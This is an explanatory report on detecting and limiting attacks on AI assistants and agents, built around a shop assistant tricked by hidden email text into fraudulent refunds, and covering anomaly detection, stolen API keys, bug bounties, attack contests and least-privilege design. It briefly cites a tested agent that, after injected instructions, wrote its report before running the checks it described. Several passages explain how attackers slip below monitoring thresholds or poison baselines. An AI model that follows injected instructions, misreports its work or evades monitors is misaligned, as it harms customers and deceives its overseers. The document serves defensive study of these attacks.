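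Text probability measures how predictable a message is to a language model. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas found that the strings of odd characters produced by the GCG attack score far higher, but that many harmless prompts also score high enough to make a simple threshold impractical. At the shop, an email full of tracking numbers might exceed the threshold, but the white text would not, because "refund this order to a different card" is ordinary English.

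An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts about similar things have similar lists. The shop could compute an embedding for each email and measure its distance from the nearest group of past emails. This would detect someone using the assistant to write code. But the embedding of a hidden refund request would be close to those of genuine refund requests, and in a long email about delivery, the hidden request would barely change the embedding of the whole text.

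Repeated probing is visible only across several messages. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* describes an attacker who sends many queries and adjusts them based on the responses, and it recommends query rate limits and anomaly detection. Most attempts in Dziemian and colleagues' contest failed, so a beginner attacking the shop might well send dozens of similar emails in an afternoon. A more careful attacker would build a copy of the assistant to practise on, or use a new address for each email. The shop should therefore look for similar wording across senders as well as frequent messages from one sender.

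For agents, the shop can also use the order of tool calls, though how well this works depends on how much of each call it keeps. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors given only tool names, response lengths and a scrambled code for the arguments with detectors given the text of the arguments and responses. It measured the chance that a randomly chosen attacked session would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, where guessing would give 50%. The detectors reached about 64% without the text and more than 89% with it.

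This is a problem for a deployer that has kept OpenTelemetry's defaults and so lacks that text. The size of the gap is less certain. Zavrak trained the detectors on labelled attacks, and the ordinary sessions came from eight models while the attacked ones all came from one, so some of the improvement may come from the detectors recognising how that model writes.

### A refund without an order lookup

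Suppose the shop has three months of records, covering 30,000 emails, and counts what the assistant did immediately after reading each one.

| Next action | Times | Share | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 24,000 | 80% | 0.3 |
| Search the policy pages | 4,500 | 15% | 2.7 |
| Reply | 1,494 | 5% | 4.3 |
| Issue a refund | 6 | 0.02% | 12.3 |

The score is −log₂ of the share, so it rises by one each time the action becomes half as common. If the shop sets its threshold at 10 bits, any step rarer than about 1 in 1,000 will raise an alert. When an email leads the assistant to issue a refund without looking up the order, the score is −log₂(6/30,000) = 12.3, so the system holds the refund. A step that had never happened would have an infinite score, so the shop would add a small number to every count.

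Based on past activity, the alert would go off about twice a month for harmless reasons, perhaps because the payment system timed out and the assistant tried again in a new session. Staff could easily check two cases a month.

The email about order 5512 would get past this rule, because the assistant looked up the order before refunding it. If one lookup in ten leads to a refund, that step scores only 3.3. To catch this email, the shop would need a profile that includes the subject of the email. Of 9,000 past enquiries about delivery, perhaps three ended with a refund to a new card, so this refund would score 11.6 and trigger an alert.

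A thief who guessed this could ask for a refund in the visible part of the email. The assistant's behaviour would then match the subject, and only the new card would be unusual. If one refund request in 25 involves a new card, the score falls to 4.6. The deviation score would no longer help, although the open request would give staff or a second model more to question.

### Stolen keys

Anomaly detection has succeeded most clearly against the theft of AI access, which security companies call LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises investigations by Google and its subsidiary Mandiant. In one case, a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and the victim was billed nearly a million dollars. The stolen keys supplied a service called Jet Night, which sells supposedly unlimited access to leading models for about $60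 a month.

In *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, Shivam describes a May 2026 case, investigated by CrowdStrike, in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the cloud service's rate limit slowed him down. If that happened to the shop, the day's call count would be over 4,000 standard deviations above normal, and a fixed limit would catch it just as well. Catching it in time would be harder, because at roughly $2,000 a minute the damage would be done before anyone saw the daily total.

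In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had not been using the AI service, and the intruders turned it on themselves. Normal use was zero, which is the easiest baseline to monitor against. Mandiant therefore advises companies to start by watching for changes to their AI accounts and services.

Other thieves are much harder to notice. Help Net Security also describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts. IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* quotes Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig as saying that thieves may "fly under the radar" unless they automate very heavy use. Resellers have known for some time that lighter use attracts less attention. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes one whose software held 55 keys for the Chinese company DeepSeek's models and could spread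 customers' requests among them.

If all of those keys had the same profile as the shop's, the reseller could make 150 extra calls a day with each one, for a total of 8,250 stolen calls a day. Each victim's score on an average day would still be only 1.25. The provider might notice that 55 unrelated customers had begun sending similar requests, but none of the customers could.

Attackers can also use accounts too new to have a history. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, one attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud system, mainly to get around usage limits. Denning's model gave new users a standard profile, but that would help little against accounts that exist for an hour. The company should instead profile the whole project, because a sudden run of new accounts would be unusual there.

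The published cases probably make anomaly detection look better than it is, because investigators hear about thefts that produce an unexpectedly large bill, while a victim who loses $50 a month may never report the theft.

### Agents with narrow duties

Learning normal use also suits an agent that always does the same job. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns from records of an agent's normal tool calls. One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It extracts the symptoms, looks up which department treats them, then fetches that department's checklist. The detector learns from past sessions which tools follow which others, and which can be reordered without affecting the result. A language model then turns groups of similar sessions into rules, such as "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

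A new session has to pass two checks. If the tools appear in an order the detector hasn't seen, it raises an alert. If the order is familiar, a language model checks whether the contents fit the rules. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, for example, would also raise an alert. With DeepSeek-V3, the system caught 96% of the abnormal sessions at the clinic and flagged about 3% of the ordinary ones. The same model without the profile caught 78% of the abnormal sessions.

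Liu and colleagues then tested the system on a technology company's working agent, which looked for security flaws in software. In one attack, testers hid instructions in a configuration file the agent would read, and the agent wrote its report before running the checks the report was supposed to describe. No single step looked malicious. The detector caught 132 of the 140 sessions in which testers had disrupted the agent's sequence of steps.

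These results show that learning normal use can work without a list of attacks, at least for agents like these. But the researchers made the anomalies themselves, many by breaking the order or logic that the detector checks. An attack that got the clinic's agent to leak a patient's symptoms through a permitted tool, called in the usual order, would be a harder test.

### When normal use is broad or changes

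Use of a general chatbot has no routine like the clinic's. The same person may ask for a poem one day and help with a tax form the next, so past requests do little to predict later ones. A profile of normal use broad enough to cover this variety will also cover most jailbreaks, since many of them are written as stories, role play or technical questions. A narrower profile will mostly flag harmless users with unusual interests.

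Even the shop's assistant will be used in new ways. In December, people who have received presents may start asking for refunds to their own cards without knowing the order number. Their requests would repeatedly set off the lookup rule until someone changed the profile, and a thief's request that week would be hard to pick out among them.

Changes to the service cause similar problems. A new model version may search the policy pages before it looks up the order, or skip a step that the old one always took. Abbasi and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar tool names, although with detectors that had also been trained on labelled attacks. As the detectors went from recognising every tool to recognising none, one's false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% and another's from under 5% to 74%. The second detector's training had not included unknown tools. When the researchers hid some of the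 names during training, its false alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

The shop could prepare for a model update by running last month's emails through the new version, with the refund tool disconnected, and building a new profile from the results. This costs some money and only works if the shop has kept the emails.

Attacks already present in the training period are harder to handle because nobody knows they are there. Suppose a thief had discovered the refund without a lookup before the shop began counting, and used it 54 times during the count. The table would then show 60 such refunds instead of six, the score would drop from 12.3 to 9.0, and his next attempt would fall below the threshold. TraceAegis is more exposed to this problem because, by design, new records can add to the relationships it has learned but never remove one. A single attack in the training records could therefore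 make the order of tools it used permanently acceptable.

The usual remedy is to have people inspect the rarest sessions before using them for training. That would probably catch six strange refunds, but it is less likely to catch 54, because that many would look routine.

### Grouping conversations

A provider can look for unusual patterns across millions of conversations, including some that no single customer could see. Reading them all would be impossible and would invade people's privacy. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes one way around this. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software converts the summaries to embeddings and groups similar ones. The model then names and describes each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. The system discards groups with too few users and checks the descriptions for private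 information. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

Clio found misuse that Anthropic's classifiers had missed, including a network of accounts producing text to manipulate search engine rankings. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier checking one at a time had nothing to flag, but the accounts used very similar prompts and stood out as a group. Clio also showed that the classifiers sometimes missed harmful material when a user asked for a translation of it.

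The same comparison exposed false alarms. The classifiers had flagged job seekers who wanted help with their own CVs, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players working out combat statistics. An analyst could see that these conversations were harmless once they appeared together under a plain description.

*Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (Anthropic, 2025) later extended the idea by summarising each session in which a model operated a computer, then summarising the summaries for human reviewers. This helps with activities such as click farms, where individually innocent clicks add up to harm. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models, probably to train their own. One network had mixed these requests with unrelated customers' traffic,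 which would have made each account look more normal.

*Urania* (2025), by Google researchers, groups conversations under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that, roughly, the published results are almost equally likely whether or not any one conversation is in the data. This protects users better than relying on a model to leave out names, but it also prevents a single attack from noticeably affecting the results. Clio's minimum group size has a similar effect. Both methods therefore suit campaigns involving many accounts, and would reveal nothing to the shop's provider about one email with white text. For safety investigations, however, Anthropic allows a small number of staff to trace Clio's groups back to accounts.

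Analysts still have to find out what an unusual group is doing. When Anthropic grouped nearly a million tool calls by agents in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it couldn't always tell whether a dangerous-looking action was real or part of a security test. The shop would have the same difficulty. If it grouped a week's emails and found 40 customers asking for refunds to new cards in nearly the same words, it might reasonably suspect a gang, but a bank might have replaced its customers' cards and suggested the wording.

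## The case for paying outsiders to find attacks

Cataloguing attacks and learning normal use both leave an AI system's operator waiting for attackers to act. If attackers are rare or good at hiding, the operator could wait years for enough confirmed attacks to learn from. It could instead pay outsiders to attack the system. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws under published rules. An attack contest usually lasts a few weeks and offers prizes to many people attacking the same systems.

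Attacks found by paid testers come with labels, which makes them useful to anyone monitoring a service. Unlike a thief, a tester who gets a refund out of the shop's assistant reports the attack so that she can be paid. She sends the shop the email she used, the time she sent it and proof that it worked. The shop can then find that email in its logs and check whether it triggered an alert.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) cites earlier research finding that bounties for ordinary software bring in more reports of flaws, often at a lower cost than a company's own security work. Whether bounties work as well for language models depends largely on what their rules reward.

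### From the offer to the payment

The shop would first have to set a scope, which lists the systems people may attack and the flaws it will pay for. The scope might include any email that causes an unauthorised refund or reveals another customer's address. The shop couldn't invite people to attack the provider's model, because it doesn't own the model. A tester may not know whether a flaw lies in the shop's software or in the model, or even which model the shop uses. Piao and colleagues suggest that companies in the shop's position either forward such reports to the provider or tell testers which AI services they depend on.

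Safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules. Without it, a tester who tricked an AI assistant into issuing a refund could face a fraud complaint. Anthropic makes this promise in its public security bounty on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes for many companies. Testers must do no more than they need to prove a flaw, and must report any data they come across by accident. Anthropic alone decides whether a tester acted in good faith.

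Anthropic also requires testers to put their HackerOne name in a header on each request, to help it investigate their reports. The shop should copy this idea, perhaps by giving testers special email addresses. Otherwise, 300 test emails could look like a surge in real attacks, or become part of its baseline of normal activity.

The company has to triage each report, checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. 0DIN, a bounty programme that Mozilla runs for flaws in other companies' AI products, also pays some later reporters. If a second report of a flaw of medium or higher severity arrives within seven days of the first, the testers share the reward. For minor flaws, the second person gets half the bounty and the third gets a fifth.

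Severity then helps to set the payment, but people disagree about how to measure it for language models. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Reviewers score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily the attacker could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, in December 2021 would have been serious if no other tool could find the flaw then. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. None of the four scores depends on how often criminals use the jailbreak.

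A high severity score doesn't guarantee a large payment. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes a researcher who showed that injected instructions could make coding agents steal secrets. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100, the amount its current rules offer for reports that lead only to a warning in the documentation. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed a similar report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500. Google also paid for a flaw in its agent.

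None of the three published an advisory or gave the flaws a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability, so companies using these agents had no official notice to check their logs against. 0DIN does plan to publish what it buys. It gives an application's maker up to 120 days to fix a flaw, but withholds details of a model flaw until it decides that mainstream models are no longer seriously affected.

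### What AI companies accept

Piao, Woods and Li, at the University of Edinburgh, took 264 AI companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched company websites, the main bounty platforms and search engines for each company's reporting rules, and found 168 sets. They also used archived copies to trace how the rules that mentioned AI had changed up to August 2025. The sample excluded businesses that merely put a chatbot on their website, such as the shop.

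The study found no reporting channel for 96 of the companies (36%), not even an email address for security problems. About 40% paid for reports. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned flaws specific to AI, though nearly half of the companies that make models did. This table shows how often the rules accepted or excluded some of the flaws they named.

| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
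| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |
| Using up resources | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are small, and a company that doesn't mention prompt injection may still accept reports of it. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no rule about AI flaws but fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run commands on a user's machine.

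The same attack can also belong in more than one row. A tester could report the email with the white text as a prompt injection, which is how it works, or as an unauthorised payment, which is what it did. Piao and colleagues found that companies were much more likely to accept flaws defined by their results, such as access to another customer's data. A tester who wants to be paid therefore has a good reason to describe the refund and barely mention the injection, so a count of reports by type partly reflects what testers think companies will pay for.

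Eight of the companies that excluded AI flaws did so because they wanted proof of a security impact, seven because they considered the behaviour normal for a language model, and five because the results could not be reproduced reliably. A few called the risk low or said they could not patch the flaw directly.

Google wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person using it, and that it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. If one tester asks for a forbidden recipe in a poem and another asks for it in a play, a company that pays only the first reporter has to decide whether the second has found anything new.

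These are sensible reasons for not paying, since a bounty budget should go on problems the company can confirm and fix. But not paying leaves gaps in the evidence. Piao and colleagues compared the rules with 320 incidents that involved companies in their sample and occurred by the end of 2024. The incidents came from a public database that relies heavily on news reports. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems.

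We can infer little about attackers from this mismatch, because many of the incidents were failures that needed no attacker, and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than a stolen refund. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that companies may fix technical flaws quietly and that some attackers are never noticed. They would prefer that companies track harmful answers through separate reporting channels and usage monitoring, instead of paying outsiders for every one.

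### The rules in 2026

Several large companies now pay outsiders to report prompt injections that harm someone other than the attacker. OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March that covers attacks in which third-party text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. Microsoft usually won't pay for an injection that affects only the person who typed it, or for a leaked system prompt. Google's examples of attacks worth paying for include an injection that unlocks someone's front door through Google Home, according to Particle News.

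The top rewards vary considerably. The figures for Google come from Particle News, those for OpenAI from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and those for Microsoft from a 2025 Techzine report. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) describe the invitation-only programmes in the last two rows of the table.

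| Programme | What earns the most | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI bounty | Harmful actions by a major product | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft's Copilot bounty | Code injection or manipulation of the model | $30,000 |
| 0DIN | Running commands through an AI application, or stealing a model | $15,000 |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Serious, reproducible harm by an agent | $7,500 |
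| Anthropic's model safety bounty | A new universal jailbreak | $35,000 |
| OpenAI's biology campaign, April to June 2026 | The first universal jailbreak | $25,000 |

0DIN pays according to what the injected text can make an application do. Its *Program Scope* lists rewards of $1,000 to $5,000 for reading private data, $2,500 to $7,500 for changing data, and $5,000 to $15,000 for running commands. 0DIN doesn't cover the shop's application. If it did, showing how to get a fraudulent £40 refund would probably count as changing data and earn the tester at least $2,500.

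A thief has different incentives from a tester. He gets £40 each time, so he needs a trick that keeps working, which can be one that someone published last year. The tester earns nothing for an old trick but can profit from a strange and difficult one that works once in a demonstration. Bounties therefore tend to bring in new attacks, even though criminals may be content to use old ones.

OpenAI also requires a hijacking attack to work at least half the time. This spares its staff from chasing flukes, but would exclude many attacks that a thief could use. Suppose an email gets a refund from the shop's assistant one time in five. If each attempt is independent and the thief sends it ten times, his chance of at least one refund is

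1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

or 89%. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the threshold is far too high because some attacks need to work only once to cause serious harm.

A universal jailbreak can be much more dangerous than most jailbreaks because it makes a model answer almost any forbidden question, rather than only a few. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty but has a separate programme that invites approved testers to look for universal ones. Testers get a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model, protected by the same classifiers as the public version. The reward depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

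One of Anthropic's stated aims is to check whether its monitoring systems detect the attempts. Anthropic knows who the testers are and can compare their reports with its alerts, which gives it the evidence that defenders lack. But testers must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they can't publish a jailbreak without permission even after Anthropic has fixed it. Companies like the shop learn nothing from the results unless Anthropic chooses to release them.

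In mid-2026 Anthropic also began accepting reports of jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models. People sometimes disagree about whether such a jailbreak has succeeded. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that when a researcher published examples of one, Anthropic replied that some of the text hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information anyone could find.

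### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral had a dispute over the rules of Anthropic's security bounty. Cathedral's researchers had spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software without success. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages.

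Anthropic said that Cathedral broke the rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the company's systems. Cathedral said in its report that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice, according to Inc. Russia. Both accounts could be partly true, because testers and companies may disagree about how much access is needed to prove a flaw.

This was an ordinary break-in rather than an attack on a language-model service, but the dispute matters for monitoring. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the report arrived, and that it cut off access the same day. To calculate the share its monitoring caught, Anthropic would need a complete list of what the agents did. If a tester leaves out 20 actions that raised no alert, the calculated share will be too high.

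### Attack contests

Bounty programmes receive reports of successful attacks but rarely of failed ones. Contest organisers can record both, because every participant attacks through a system that the organisers run.

HackAPrompt, held in 2023, was one of the first large contests. More than 2,800 people sent over 600,000 prompts to three language models, and the organisers released the prompts. In most levels, the goal was to make the model print "I have been PWNED". People could practise freely before entering their best attempts. About 8% of the practice prompts worked, compared with 83% of those they entered. Bounty programmes receive something closer to the second group, so we can learn very little from their reports about how often attempts fail.

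The rules also influenced the attacks. HackAPrompt gave more points for shorter prompts, so its data probably contains a larger share of short attacks than a real system would receive. A thief writing to the shop has no reason to keep his message short, and might hide his instruction in a long complaint about a pair of boots.

LLMail-Inject, a contest that Microsoft and academic partners ran in 2024 and 2025, was closer to the shop's problem. Contestants wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a specific message to an address the organisers had chosen, while getting past defences meant to detect or block injections. The organisers published 208,095 different attacks by 839 people, which are useful for testing an email assistant. But every contestant tried to trigger the same action, and an assistant that issues refunds can go wrong in other ways.

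Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a larger contest in 2025 against 22 agents in 44 scenarios, including some in which the agent handled private data or money. Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 of which got an agent to break its rules. Gray Swan turned the strongest attacks into a test for newer models.

About 3% of attempts succeeded in this contest, roughly the same share as in the one Dziemian and colleagues reported. This is not a reliable estimate of how often prompt injection usually succeeds, because contestants may send hundreds of slightly different versions of one idea, and a single person who finds a weakness can add thousands of successes. Organisers can reduce this distortion by removing near-copies or counting people instead of prompts, but each method gives a different figure.

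Contests also attract people who enjoy them, and these people may not attack the way criminals do. A contestant might spend three weekends on a problem for a place on the leaderboard and then lose interest. A thief would move on to an easier shop after ten minutes, and a professional gang might write a program to try the same email on every shop it could find.

### What a successful attack can prove

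A working attack proves that the flaw exists in the version tested. This is useful because staff often don't know what their assistant can do until somebody shows them. If a tester gets one refund with white text, the shop's staff no longer have to argue about whether such an attack is possible.

A contest also gives a rough idea of how much effort an attack takes. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, about one attempt in 200 succeeded against the most resistant model and about one in 12 against the least resistant. A thief willing to send 20 emails but not 500 would probably give up on the most resistant model and succeed against the least resistant, if his attempts resemble the contestants'. A bounty report gives less precise evidence of effort, though the tester may say how long she worked or which tools she used.

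The shop can also test a fix by resending the reported email. Suppose the email produced a refund in 60 of 200 trials before the fix and in none of 200 afterwards. The fix has clearly helped, but the email might still work occasionally. As a rough rule, after n failures in a row, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/n, which here is 3/200, or 1.5%. That result applies only to the email tested, so the shop should also try rewording and translating it.

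Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a fix prompted by outside researchers. Soon after Fable 5's release in June, researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work, but still trained a new classifier, which now blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during routine programming.

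0DIN tests each newly released model against its whole collection of older jailbreaks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. This suggests that defences against known jailbreaks are improving quickly, but the improvement may be smaller than it looks because 0DIN had to stop testing Fable 5 early when Anthropic temporarily withdrew it. Hall also doesn't say how many jailbreaks the collection contains, so we can't turn the counts into success rates. 0DIN sells security testing, so it has an interest in finding that some jailbreaks still work.

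None of these results shows how often criminals use an attack or what they want from it. Testers choose their targets based on what they will be paid for. If the shop offered £1,000 for fraudulent refunds and nothing for leaked addresses, it would receive many reports about refunds, even if thieves were more interested in the addresses.

Some common crimes are almost entirely missing from bounty reports. Anthropic's public security bounty reasonably excludes phishing, account takeovers and denial-of-service attacks, because testing them could hurt customers or staff. Google pays small amounts for reports of some attacks that deny service to other users. But a thief who runs up someone's bill with a stolen key may well have got the key by phishing, so a company that planned its monitoring from bounty reports alone would probably spend too little on detecting stolen access and inflated bills.

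### Why counting reports doesn't count attacks

Reports can rise even when attacks don't. Suppose the shop gets 12 reports in the first year of its bounty, of which three are duplicates and one describes an attack that doesn't work. The next year it doubles the reward, testers have better AI tools, and it gets 90 reports, of which 50 are duplicates and 25 describe attacks that don't work. Reports have risen more than sevenfold, but the number of real flaws reported has gone from eight to 15, and the number of thieves might have fallen over the same period.

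Microsoft's experience shows how much a bounty program's rules affect what outsiders report. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the company widened its bounties and received more than 300 additional reports, paying over $800,000 for flaws that wouldn't previously have qualified. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* says the company paid $20 million to 562 researchers that year, up from $17 million to 344 the year before. These figures cover all of Microsoft's products and can't be used to tell whether attacks had become more common.

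Better tools can have an even larger effect. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and both Anthropic and OpenAI then began using their models to look for flaws in important software. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the number of serious flaws added to the public CVE records in June was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the announcement. Most of these flaws had presumably existed for some time, and people had become much better at finding them.

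AI tools also make it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Banning AI would exclude good work too, since Cathedral's agents found a real way in after its people had failed. Anthropic may close false or purely theoretical reports written by AI, and it requires a working demonstration with each submission. This saves its staff time but makes its count of flaws harder to compare with other companies' counts, because a company that logs every report it receives will appear to have many more problems than one that accepts only working demonstrations.

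Duplicates are a nuisance for triage staff, but they can help to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two groups test the shop's assistant separately. One finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, and ten flaws are on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's flaws, so it may have found about half of all the flaws there are. The estimate is

(20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The groups found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. For flaws, the estimate will usually be too low, because both groups tend to find the easy ones. It also depends on telling flaws apart, which Google found difficult with jailbreaks. If the shop's staff decided that only five of the ten matches were the same flaw, the estimated total would double to 60.

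A bounty that pays only the first reporter makes this harder, because people who suspect that someone else has already reported a flaw may not report it too. Even if the method accurately estimated how many flaws exist, the shop would still not know how many thieves were using them.

A lack of reports is just as hard to interpret. The Effective Altruism Forum post found that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports, and that recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. Its author thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. But it's also possible that few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI rejects reports others would accept. OpenAI doesn't publish the rejected reports, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

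Bounty programs sometimes turn away reports of a problem because it is already well known. Microsoft usually doesn't pay for types of flaw that it is already trying to fix across its products. Anthropic is working on a broader fix for a weakness in Claude Code, its programming tool, that lets commands run without the user's permission. It has warned testers that it will probably close reports about this weakness as duplicates in the meantime. Until the fix is finished, the number of accepted reports could fall to zero even though attackers could still use the flaw.

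### The defenders' reply

People who run bounties can agree with nearly all of this and still think the money is well spent. A bounty can reveal weaknesses for them to fix, even if it doesn't show how many attackers there are.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google's staff combine bounty reports with attacks from their own testers, automated tests and public sources. They reproduce each attack, check whether they already have it, record its method and effect, and assign someone to deal with it. If an attack is urgent, they can immediately change a setting or block a pattern of text. They also generate variations of each attack to train their detectors, and set some aside for testing.

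Google then attacks products such as Gmail and Docs with each new defence switched on and off to measure its effect. This requires only a repeatable set of attacks, not a base rate. Gavish says that attacks on Google's model now succeed less often but gives no figures, so other companies can't judge the size of the improvement.

Bounties can also indirectly improve the record of real attacks. Once the shop has a tester's email and knows which refund it caused, it can search the past year's logs for similar emails and refunds that followed the same steps. It might find that a thief had been using the trick since March. Finding nothing would be weak but useful evidence that nobody had used it, provided the shop had kept the text of the emails.

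The reply is less convincing when the flaw has no lasting fix. Testers can keep finding new wordings of the same injection as long as the assistant reads customers' emails and can send money to any card. The shop could pay for 50 of them and be little safer. Its staff would do better to treat the first few as a sign that the assistant has too much power, and spend the rest of the bounty on reducing it.

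A small company would probably find a few hired testers more useful than a public bounty, which can bring in more reports than its staff can read. The shop could give the testers a copy of the assistant, some made-up orders and payment cards that don't work, and ask them to record everything they try. If they carry out 40 successful attacks and the shop's monitoring flags 22, its detection rate for these attacks is 55%. With so few attacks, though, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The shop should also read the records of the other 18 closely to see what a successful theft looks like when no alert goes off.

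## The case for limiting damage instead of relying on detection

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers should expect some prompt injections to succeed and should build their systems so that these do little harm. His guidance starts with SQL injection, an older attack that programmers have learned to prevent.

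Suppose the shop's website has a form where customers enter their email address to see where a parcel is going. Careless code might paste whatever they type into a database command:

SELECT address FROM orders WHERE email = 'ana@example.com'

An attacker could type `x' OR '1'='1` instead of an email address. The quotation mark after the x ends the text early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every order, and the attacker gets every customer's address.

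Parameterised queries prevent this attack. The program sends the command with a gap for the email address, and sends the address separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats anything in the gap as text to search for. The attacker's input matches no customer's email address, so the search returns nothing. The shop doesn't have to recognise the attack or know how often people try it.

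Language models don't separate instructions from data, because they read both as one sequence of tokens. A developer can put markers around a customer's email and tell the model to treat it as data, but this only makes an attack less likely to work. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks.

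A detector doesn't solve this, because a thief can keep trying. If the shop's detector caught 95% of hidden refund requests, a thief who sent 20 versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the attempts were independent. The shop also doesn't know whether the true detection rate is 95% or 50%. But if its payment software allows only 20 refunds a day of up to £40 each, it can't lose more than £800 a day this way, whatever the detection rate.

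### Limits on the shop's assistant

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the powers its job requires, a principle Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. If the shop removes the card field from its refund tool and always refunds the card used for the purchase, the email about order 5512 can't cause a refund to any other card, however it is worded. The thief could still trigger a refund to the buyer's card, but this would help him only if he were the buyer and wanted to keep both the boots and the money. The software should therefore also check that the courier has marked the parcel as lost or returned.

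David C also recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, an assistant handling a customer's email should be able to look up only the orders that customer could see by logging in to the shop's website. *AgentSecBench* (2026) tested a similar restriction. Filtering records before they reached the model removed the measured leaks between customers, while putting markers around untrusted text left many.

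Limiting damage requires restricting how an assistant can use its tools, as well as which tools it can use. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant updating a rent payment, which needs the same tool that a thief would use to redirect a payment to himself. The researchers also tested permissions on AgentDojo, an agent benchmark. Permitting the tools each task needed, with any details, would have allowed 99 of 609 attacks, while permitting only the exact details each task needed would have allowed one.

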